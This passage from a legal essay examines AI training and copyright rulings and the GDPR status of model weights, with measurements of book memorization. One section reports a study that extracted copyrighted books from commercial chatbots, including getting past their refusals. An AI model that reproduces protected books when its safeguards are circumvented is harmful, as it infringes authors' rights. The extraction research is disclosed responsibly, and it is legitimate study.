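The US Copyright Office rejected the learning comparison in its May 2025 report on training, before either California ruling. It pointed out that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn, and that a student, for example, may not copy every book in a library for private study. It also objected that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers make perfect copies and produce a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

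The student in the library is the better objection because it applies even if training is exactly like human learning. A person who copied books to learn from them would still need a defence for the copying. Similarity to learning can help show that developers had a good purpose, but it cannot show that they need no defence.

How a model learns matters less. Chhabria was right that people don't read by guessing trillions of hidden words, but a pupil who learned French entirely from fill-in-the-blank exercises would still have learned French. The copyright statute deals with copies and markets, and an unusual way of learning doesn't change either of them.

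Scale matters much more. Alsup accepted that developers need hundreds of thousands of books to train a model, even when most of the training text comes from elsewhere. A person reading a book a day would need more than 270 years to read 100,000. The difference in output is even greater, because one trained model can write for millions of customers at once. Partly for this reason, the Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls Alsup's comparison absurd.

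A defender of Alsup could reply that mass schooling also produced an enormous number of new writers, and nobody thought that authors should be paid for the competition. But schooling produced them over generations, and each still had to write their own books. A judge who thinks, like Chhabria, that the Copyright Act exists to preserve the incentive to write will find the difference in speed decisive, while one who thinks the Act ignores competition from new works will find it irrelevant.

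Substitution separates the cases most clearly:

| | Pupil with library books | Claude (*Bartz*) | Llama (*Kadrey*) | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies made to learn | None | Whole books, many times over | Whole books | 2,243 headnotes |
| Output | The pupil's own writing | New text, with no infringing output alleged | New text, with at most 50 tokens from a plaintiff's book | Passages from public court opinions |
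| Competition with the source | Remote | Competing books, which Alsup assumed | Likely, but unproven | Direct and intended |
| Result | No claim | Training fair, pirated library not | Fair on the evidence | Not fair |

ROSS lost even though it copied far less than Anthropic or Meta and its product didn't show users the headnotes. The product's purpose and its competition with Westlaw can explain that result.

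### What the metaphor contributed

Smit thinks the word "learning" decided *Bartz*. On his reading, Alsup reasoned that learning is free and training is learning, so training is free. Smit considers "training is learning" a metaphor that Alsup took literally, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Smit also describes a "reverse reductio", in which Alsup argued that if authors could charge for training, they could also charge schoolchildren for learning to read, which is absurd. But that argument works only if models and children are already equivalent. Smit calls this use of the metaphor circular in *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a shorter version of his article published by Wolters Kluwer.

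The circularity charge is weak against Alsup's discussion of purpose, because the authors had proposed the comparison between training and human learning, and he was entitled to show that it supported a conclusion they opposed. The charge is stronger against his discussion of the market. The authors' prediction of a flood of books did not depend on any resemblance between models and people, and Alsup introduced the comparison to schoolchildren himself.

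However, Alsup probably did not take the metaphor literally. In his Northern District of California order, he described training as mapping statistical relationships between fragments of text so that a model could respond "as if it were a human". Smit concedes in a footnote that Alsup may have thought the two kinds of learning were only similar enough for the law to treat alike, but says he should then have given reasons. This is the better criticism, because Alsup never explained why the similarities between a model and a child matter more than the differences in copying and scale.

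A court can find fair use without comparing training to human learning. Chhabria rejected the comparison but still found training transformative and ruled for Meta. Alsup could also have dismissed the market harm without mentioning children. He cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which a games company copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible games. The appeals court held that the resulting competition did not count against the games company.

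Chhabria also distinguished *Sega*, reasoning that Accolade wanted only the functional parts of the code, which copyright doesn't protect, whereas a language model benefits from the authors' choice and order of words. A higher court could settle that dispute by interpreting the Copyright Act, without deciding whether a model learns.

EU law has no general fair-use defence, but it permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Courts in Hamburg and Munich have said that this exception can cover AI training. To rely on it, commercial developers must have lawful access to the works and respect owners who opt out. Smit expects the arguments about learning to return in another form in Europe, because the exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Judges may then have to decide whether competition from a model's output counts as such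 a conflict, even when the output copies nothing.

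## Whether a model contains copies of its training texts

The fair-use rulings on training did not decide whether a model's finished weights also contain copies, and courts paid little attention to that question until November 2025. The answer matters most for downloadable models, because if the weights do contain copies, each download would copy the memorized works again.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

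GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine German authors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT returned large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. On November 11, 2025, Munich Regional Court I largely ruled for GEMA. The judges were convinced that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

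The evidence came from the models' behavior. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* gives the probabilities of the memorized tokens as "often close to 100%". This is good evidence of memorization, because a model that had only picked up the general style of German pop songs would spread its probability over many possible next words.

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", so a reproduction doesn't have to be a file or have any particular format. Once the judges accepted that the lyrics could be recovered from the weights, they readily classified the weights as a reproduction. They found two infringements, one in the model and one in the chatbot's answers.

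OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to copies that developers make while assembling training data, but not to the training of the model itself. The judges reasoned that lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception by treating incidental memorization as infringement. The objection has some force because developers don't know how to train a large model that memorizes nothing, so an exception that no longer applies once a model memorizes any text is of limited use to them.

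The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The regional court has again ruled largely in GEMA's favor, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but that judgment isn't final either. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development.

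The London court reached the opposite conclusion a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that the training data included images with Getty's watermark, but Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. That left a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into Britain.

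Stability replied that the model was not an "article" under the British statute, because it was intangible, and that it was not a copy of anything. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first defence. An article can be intangible, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its account of the case, so a download can bring an infringing copy into Britain. She accepted the second defence because the model contained only weights derived from statistical analysis of the images and so was not a literal copy of them, according to a summary by the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn.

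Getty argued that the model infringed because Stability could not have made it without copying Getty's photographs, and never claimed that the model stored them. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq explains that Getty relied on section 27 of the statute, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain "would have constituted an infringement". The judge rejected Getty's view that the model infringed even if it contained none of the photographs.

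| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical premise | The lyrics can be recovered from the weights | The weights contain results of statistical analysis, not images |
| Evidence | Lyrics returned largely verbatim after simple queries | Getty did not argue that the model stored copies |
| Legal words | "Reproduction" | "Infringing copy" |
| Result | Model and outputs infringe | Model is not an infringing copy |

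The rulings are therefore easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. Neither side tested the English premise because neither had a reason to, and it is too broad as a general statement about Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper point out that researchers have extracted some training images from that model. A photographer who could show that the weights encode a particular picture would be making a different argument from the one Getty lost.

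Getty's appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy", so the judges have no evidence of memorization to weigh and are unlikely to settle whether models contain copies of their training data. In December 2025 the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal and refused Stability permission to challenge the limited trade mark findings against it, as Popple and Acton (2026) report. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she called the point of law "both novel and important" and thought the ruling on it could affect other intangible articles, such as software. When the law firm Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* in 2026, Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

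### Memorization, extraction and compression

A model has memorized a text when it assigns that text a much higher probability than the alternatives, and extraction means getting the text out by prompting. If a model exactly reproduces a long, distinctive passage, the passage must be encoded in its weights, since it could not have come from anywhere else. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text is not encoded there, because a better method may succeed later.

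Compression links the two. A compression program can use a language model's predictions to shorten a text, spending about −log₂(*p*) bits on a token to which the model gives probability *p*, so the likelier a token is, the fewer bits it takes. In this exact sense, every language model compresses text, including text outside its training data. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann added that some parts of the picture are much sharper than others.

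The chance that a model continues a prompt with a particular passage of 50 tokens, about 200 characters, is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token given everything before it. If every token has the same probability, the product is that probability raised to the fiftieth power.

| Probability of each token | Chance of the whole passage | Bits needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.7 |
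| 0.9 | 0.5%, or 1 in 194 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in a quadrillion | 50 |

Small differences in the probability of each token become large over a passage. Stored as plain characters, the passage takes about 1,600 bits. With a model that gives each token a probability of 0.99, someone who has the prompt needs less than one more bit to recover it. Even in the last row the model saves many bits, but it can do that for almost any English prose, because grammar and common phrases make many words predictable.

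Researchers count the middle row as memorized, though it may seem more open to argument than the first row, where the passage appears to be "in" the model, or the last, where it appears to be absent. They usually set the cut-off at a 0.1 per cent chance that the model produces the passage, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.87 per token. Text that a model has never seen falls far below that cut-off.

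The figure of one in 194 attempts, which might make a lawyer hesitate, assumes that the software samples its tokens at random. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would reproduce the same passage every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely. It would do so even if every token had a probability of 0.5, as long as no alternative were as likely. But real passages that average 0.5 mix near-certain words with surprising ones, and greedy decoding departs from the text at the surprising ones. How easily the middle passage can be extracted therefore depends on the decoding procedure as well as the weights.

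### *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*

The best measurements for whole books come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The team tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers had used for training. The team drew half the books at random and picked the rest, including popular titles and books by the authors who sued Meta.

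They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, producing about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. In each window, they used the first 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They didn't have to generate any text, because they could read off the model's probabilities and multiply them as in the example above. They then calculated how much of each book lay in passages that the model would reproduce with more than a given probability.

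| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. The model can reproduce long stretches of *Harry Potter* but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. Models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times in their training data, and fans quote *Harry Potter* widely online. This repetition probably explains part of the difference, but much of the rest is unexplained.

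The team also checked its method for false positives. Phi 4, which was trained without whole copyrighted books, yielded only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models yielded nothing from novels published after their training except copyright notices and popular quotations. Of about 62,000 passages tested from one such novel, the most probable had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. The cut-off of one in a thousand therefore leaves a very wide margin against false positives, and the results probably understate how much the models memorized.

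Average memorization rates can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of the passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A company that calls memorization rare and a plaintiff who calls the model a copying machine can therefore both cite accurate figures. But copyright protects particular works, and a judge can learn little about another book from either the average or the most extreme case.

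The team then tried to generate a whole book in one run. Given a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a 99.2 per cent match. Most of the differences were in formatting or the use of American instead of British spelling. The researchers used beam search, a decoding method that tracks several likely continuations and picks the most probable, so repeating the run should produce the same text. Given the first sentence of *1984*, the same code produced hundreds of pages of the novel almost word for word.

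The method failed on *Sandman Slim*. The researchers tried openings of various lengths, and the model continued them with a fluent monologue by a hard-drinking killer, but the text was not Kadrey's. It still named the narrator as James Stark and mentioned his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The weights evidently encode some facts about the novel but not its sentences.

This helps to explain why the experts in *Kadrey* could extract only tiny fragments of the plaintiffs' books. Those were the right books to test for the plaintiffs' case, but the wrong ones for showing what Llama could memorize. Lemley and Cooper write that the probability of an exact 50-token continuation is over 95 per cent throughout *Harry Potter*, which doesn't fit the table above, where less than half the book reaches even 50 per cent. The near-exact copy of the whole book does not depend on that figure.

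Commercial services are harder to test because outsiders can't see the models' probabilities and companies add safeguards against reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four services in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long stretches of near-verbatim text and reported the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered in each service's best run.

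| Service | Share of the book recovered | Had to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each service and warn against treating the figures as a ranking. They tested eleven copyrighted books, and most runs recovered 10 per cent or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced almost all of a second book. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The percentages describe 2025 models that developers have since replaced. Even so, the results show how little a refusal reveals about a model's weights, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first and then produced nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

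### American law and the functional test

US judges have not yet decided whether a model's weights contain copies of its training texts. They have considered a broader theory, that a model is a "derivative work" (an adaptation, such as a translation or a film version) of everything in its training data. In 2023 a California judge dismissed that claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' suit over Stable Diffusion, and another judge called a similar claim in *Kadrey* "nonsensical". A work is derivative only if it is substantially similar to protected parts of the original, and training a model on a book does not make the model similar to the book.

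Those rulings have little bearing on memorization. The plaintiffs claimed that a model infringes every work it was trained on, which the *Sandman Slim* result contradicts. A claim that a model contains a particular novel would rest on specific evidence of similarity. In *Andersen*, the judge let an amended version of the artists' infringement claims go ahead in 2024, without deciding what the weights contained.

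The US Copyright Office's view that anything in a model's weights is a fixed copy is right about fixation, since weights stored on a disk are as permanent as any other file. But it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the weights contain a given book.

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A copy need not look like a book, and the definition covers methods of fixing a work that were unknown when Congress passed the Act in 1976. Read literally, the Act treats a work as "fixed" only if its author made or authorized the copy, so no pirated copy could ever infringe, but courts have always ignored this restriction. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the Act's wording can't settle whether a model contains copies, and they predict that judges will ask how the model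 functions. Under their test, a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

Lemley and Cooper judge whether a model contains a text by how much a user has to put in to get it out. Retrieving a document from a disk takes only its name. Microsoft Word can also produce *Harry Potter*, but only if the user types the whole book, and nobody would say that Word contains it. A model that returns 304 pages for a few opening words is much closer to the disk. For *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B is closer to Word, and they see no copy of the book in the model in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can tell.

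The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the model stores the one infringing output, it would also have to store the 999 others and, by the same reasoning, more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They prefer to say that the software composes each output on request, and they compare weights of this kind to a set of ingredients rather than a finished dish.

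Lemley and Cooper are less sure of this than the comparison makes them sound. They concede that a memorized text generated once in 1,000 attempts may still be far more probable than any of the other 999 outputs, each of which may never occur again. Sampling produces the passage with a probability of 0.9 per token about once in 194 attempts, but greedy decoding produces it on the first. They also accept that beam search often recovers passages that sampling would produce only 0.1 per cent of the time. If judges allow such methods, many of the hard cases become easy, and courts will find many more copies in models than they would with a test based on casual use.

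Under this test, a model's legal status can also change as research advances. Its weights might not count as a copy of a novel on the day of release and then count as one two years later, after someone publishes a better extraction method, even though the weights have not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence and call their result unsatisfying. They offer it as a prediction about current law.

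### Objections to treating memorization as copying

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) argues that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model doesn't infringe by memorizing Bible verses that nobody owns. It can also infringe without repeating a sentence, because copyright in a novel covers well-developed characters and plots as well as wording. The paper recommends that researchers test outputs against these legal standards instead of counting matching tokens.

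They also deny that extraction proves the model contains a copy. A PDF counts as a copy of a document because ordinary software reproduces the document from it. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains just as much information, yet arguably isn't a copy. They describe extraction as an unreliable procedure in which the researcher supplies prior knowledge and intent. Researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* by typing in other passages from the book. Getty's team obtained images with its watermark by imitating the exact structure of real Getty captions.

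Some who deny that models contain copies of their training texts compare models to brain scans. Scientists have reconstructed pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them, which shows that the scans carry information about the pictures, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate program, trained on other images, draws the picture in those studies, whereas in extraction the model generates the text itself. They add that a prompt affects whether memorized text appears in the output, not whether the model memorized it in training, and that well-designed experiments rule out the prompt as the source.

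The controls with unseen novels support that reply. If a 50-token prompt were enough to supply the next 50 tokens, the method should have worked on those novels too, and it didn't. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, the PDF comparison even supports the opposing view, because beam search is standard software and returns the book from a few words. Haviv and colleagues' argument is stronger for text that only a determined expert can extract, where the functional test mostly leads to the same conclusion.

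Two other critics object to the vocabulary. According to Lemley and Cooper, Aline Larroyed argues in *The Fallacy of the File* that "memorization" is a metaphor, that models don't store files, and that memorization is therefore irrelevant to copyright. They reply that a model can store a text without storing it as a file, and that getting a book back from a short prompt is a fact, whatever one calls it. Matthew Sag accepts that some instances of memorization matter to copyright, but he rejects talk of compression because it makes people think of MP3 files. Lemley and Cooper reply with their distinction between the everyday and technical meanings of such words.

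Sag makes a better point when he says there is no sharp line between memorizing and learning. The table of 50-token passages supports this, since the probabilities range from near certainty to near zero without a natural break. Researchers can defend a cut-off set well above chance, but it shows only that a match is not a coincidence. A judge also has to decide how much effort it can take to extract a passage before the model no longer counts as containing a copy.

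The legal scholar Oren Bracha and others say that copyright should not cover copying that never communicates a work to anyone. Haviv and colleagues take a similar view of the present law. Lemley and Cooper like the idea as policy but doubt that it is American law. Courts have enforced copyright in unpublished letters and found infringement in copies that nobody used.

### What follows if the weights are a copy

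A finding that a model's weights contain copies of its training texts would most burden developers who publish the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own servers, so they may make many copies but don't distribute them to the public. Meta and some other companies let anyone download their models. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to burden open models more than closed ones, but think a strict reading of the law would do so.

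American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models. A milder order would require removing only the offending articles, but engineers don't know how to delete a text completely from trained weights, and attempts can damage a model's other abilities. Developers also can't easily find out which authors to pay. The measurements on 200 books took the equivalent of 394 days on one graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, covering all of Books3 would take about a thousand GPU-years, and Books3 is a small part of the training data of a model like Llama.

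A copy is not always an infringement, however. A US court could hold that a copy inside a model is fair use for the same reasons as the training, at least while no user extracts it. It could also treat the copy as *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to infringe. Courts have excused films in which a copyrighted work appears briefly in the background, and Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this to text that users can't realistically extract. Filters would then matter legally, since a service that reliably blocks a book makes the copy harder to extract, but a downloaded model comes without the operator's filters.

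Lemley and Cooper prefer a rule that ignores dormant copies and holds companies responsible for infringing output. Courts have held that the brief buffer copies made during streaming don't legally count as copies. But weights last as long as the disk they are stored on, so adopting their rule would require judges to extend those rulings or Congress to change the statute. In Europe, the next guidance may come from a case about output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

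## Whether a model contains personal data

A model may also retain a person's details after training, which in Europe is a matter for data protection law rather than copyright. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". People can ask an organization for the personal data it holds on them, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, get the data deleted. The organization also needs a legal ground for using the data and must keep it accurate.

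Regulators agree that these duties apply when a developer trains a model on texts about people and when a chatbot's answer concerns someone, but they disagree about whether the model's weights contain personal data. If the weights do, people have rights over the model itself, and everyone who stores a copy has duties towards those people.

Two examples illustrate the dispute. The birth date of Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, appears on many web pages, so suppose that a model gives it correctly (17 July 1954) 95 per cent of the time. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison.

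### The Hamburg argument

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the city's data protection authority, concludes that language models never store personal data. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model receives the name "Mia Müller" as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
2. No single token identifies anyone. The same "M" also ends the abbreviation "LLM".
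3. In training, the weights come to represent relations between tokens. They make "ller" likelier after "Mü" than "he", which would give *Mühe*, the German for "effort". That is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller.
4. The EU's Court of Justice has treated things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person. Tokens and the relations between them do not.
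5. So a model stores no personal data, and keeping one on a server is not an activity that the GDPR regulates.

The argument that a model contains no personal data because single tokens don't identify anyone would also apply to a text file. A file containing "Mia Müller has lied" stores the sentence as numbers that stand for single characters, and none of those characters identifies her. Nobody would conclude that the file contains no personal data, because software can put the characters back in order.

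The example in step 3 is accurate but covers only the fragment just before the next token, whereas a model uses all the preceding text. After "Angela Merkel's date of birth is", the probabilities it assigns to the next token depend on her name. A random guess among the dates in an 80-year span would be right about once in 29,000 attempts. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the prompt doesn't supply the date, the information must come from the weights. It amounts to about 15 bits, less than two characters of plain text, but it is about an identifiable person.

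The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but it replied that an output can match the training data by coincidence and that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack. The Court of Justice counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate time, money and labour. The authority argued that attacks on models require expertise and access to the training data to check the results, and may be illegal in Germany. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority objected that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' skill or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

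That point is reasonable for an obscure person's phone number, but not for Merkel's birthday, which anyone can ask for in one sentence and check in an encyclopedia.

Other regulators were already divided. Denmark's regulator had compared a model to a statistical report, which draws on personal data but contains none. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, wrote in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

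### The European Board's likelihood test

In September 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. The Board brings together the national regulators, who should take "utmost account" of its opinions, but courts need not follow them.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects Hamburg's general conclusion. The Board wrote that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Regulators must decide model by model whether personal data remains.

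A model cannot count as anonymous if its purpose is to supply personal data from its training, as when a developer has tuned it to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood "for any data subject" both of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident. A data subject here is any person whose data the developer used.

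Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that only a firm's employees can use may therefore count as anonymous when a downloadable one does not. Tests against known attacks are evidence only about those attacks. Developers can strengthen their case for anonymity with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no individual's records change the weights much. They must also document their tests and safeguards. If a regulator cannot confirm anonymity from the documents, it can find that the developer has breached the duty to demonstrate compliance.

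The test is hard to pass because a model must meet it "for any data subject." If a model reliably gives Merkel's birthday, a query is almost certain to obtain her data, so the whole model is no longer anonymous. The Board didn't name any models, but a general-purpose chatbot that can answer questions about politicians without looking them up could hardly pass.

Holmen's case is harder to classify. The Board accepts that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, so the reply's errors don't rule out that the model contains his personal data. But the Board's test protects people whose data went into training, and it is unclear whether his did. ChatGPT correctly said that he had three children and got their genders right, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. Those details could have come from the weights, a lucky guess, or the conversation.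 The Decoder reported that Holmen had already asked about his brother in the same chat, and that its own attempts to get the story from ChatGPT and four other chatbots had failed. The group behind his complaint insists that others could reproduce it, but it hasn't published the evidence or the full chat.

To separate these explanations, a tester could ask the same version of the model about Holmen and several hundred other Norwegian names, each in a new conversation, and count how often the answers describe a family like his. If his name made such answers more frequent, the weights would hold something about him. The crime itself looks like the product of general patterns, since 21 years is Norway's usual maximum sentence and a likely detail in any story about a Norwegian double murder.

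### Erasure, accuracy and unlawful training

| | Hamburg authority | European Board |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a downloaded model | Outside the GDPR | Inside it, unless the model is anonymous |
| Erasure | Inputs and outputs only | Training data and, in serious cases, the model |
| Accuracy | Inputs and outputs only | Not analysed, but would extend to any personal data in the weights |
| Unlawful training | No effect on later use | Possible effect, unless the model is anonymous |

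On the Hamburg view, a person who wants something deleted can ask the company to keep it out of the chatbot's answers, but has no claim on the weights. The Board lists stronger measures for a model that its developer trained unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer, or order it to erase some or all of the training data, or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would be enough. Engineers cannot cleanly remove one text from trained weights and would have similar trouble removing one person's data, so in practice a right to erasure would often mean suppressing outputs or retraining the model.

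Holmen's complaint is about accuracy, and whether the model contains personal data matters less to it than it may seem. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, so correcting one answer does not correct the next. A filter that blocks claims about him would work whether or not the model contains personal data. His supporters object that a company cannot simply hide wrong data while continuing to process it internally, as Analytics Insight reported. This is a good objection if the weights link his name to murder, but if ChatGPT made up the story on the spot, the company has no hidden record to delete.

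The two authorities also agree about unlawful training more than the table suggests. Both accept that unlawful training does not make a model unlawful to run if the model holds no personal data. Hamburg assumes that no language model holds personal data, while the Board wants proof for each one. Under the Hamburg paper, a town council that downloads a model and runs it on its own server can ignore how the developer obtained the training data, while the Board's opinion requires the council to make a suitable check, for example whether a court or regulator has found an infringement or whether the data came from a breach.

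### One fine and two complaints

No European regulator has yet taken enforcement action that decides whether a model's weights contain personal data. The Italian authority came closest to a landmark decision in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users (Lewis Silkin, 2025). These findings concerned the training and the service, so they would not have settled the question about weights even if the fine had survived.

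The Court of Rome suspended the Italian data protection authority's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in the EU answers chiefly to the regulator in that country. OpenAI had opened an office in Dublin in September 2023, after the Italian investigation began but before the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one such fine in Europe and none still in force.

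The complaints about invented facts have also ended up in Ireland. Both come from noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for Schrems (IAPP, 2024). He is also a public figure, so a model that is reliable about Merkel isn't necessarily reliable about everyone with a public profile. Austria passed the case to Ireland, where the regulator had not dealt with it by the time of the second complaint, according to Analytics Insight.

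noyb filed that second complaint, Holmen's, in Norway in March 2025. It tried to keep the case out of Dublin, arguing in noyb (2025) that OpenAI's office there was probably a formality and did not control the model. The Irish regulator nevertheless took the lead. In November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending. It wants an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and also fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. The request for fine-tuning would test the Hamburg view directly, because it concerns the model and not just an answer.

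### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organization with no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. This might have helped a company that only stores a model's weights and cannot extract anything from them. The Swiss law firm VISCHER had already taken a similar view of existing law in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts. But a fact the model can reproduce, such as Merkel's birthday, would still be personal data for anyone able to prompt the model for it.

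The change has not become law. The Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor opposed it, and the member states dropped it from their draft in February 2026. In October they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position on October 22. (The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments, though both go by the name Digital Omnibus.)

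Another part of the proposal conflicts more with the Hamburg view. It would let developers process sensitive data, such as health records, that remains in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep it out. The Commission's wording, reproduced by the European dentists' association CED (2026), would require a developer who identifies such data "in the AI system or AI model" to remove it, or to protect it if removal takes disproportionate effort. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), gives the example of data "memorised" in a model that engineers would have to rebuild. Legislators who write such a rule have accepted that weights can hold personal data, and would also be accepting something close to a filter as a substitute for deletion.

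The member states also want to make it easier for companies to justify training on personal data as a "legitimate interest". noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and claims that processing for AI would become lawful automatically. The February draft was more cautious because it kept all the other conditions for relying on legitimate interest. If more training becomes lawful, fewer cases will depend on whether unlawful training affects the legal status of the model.

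### The same weights under two laws

Like the functional test for copyright, the Board's test depends on how hard it is to extract the material, so a model's status can change as extraction methods improve. But the two tests can produce different results for the same model, for good reasons.

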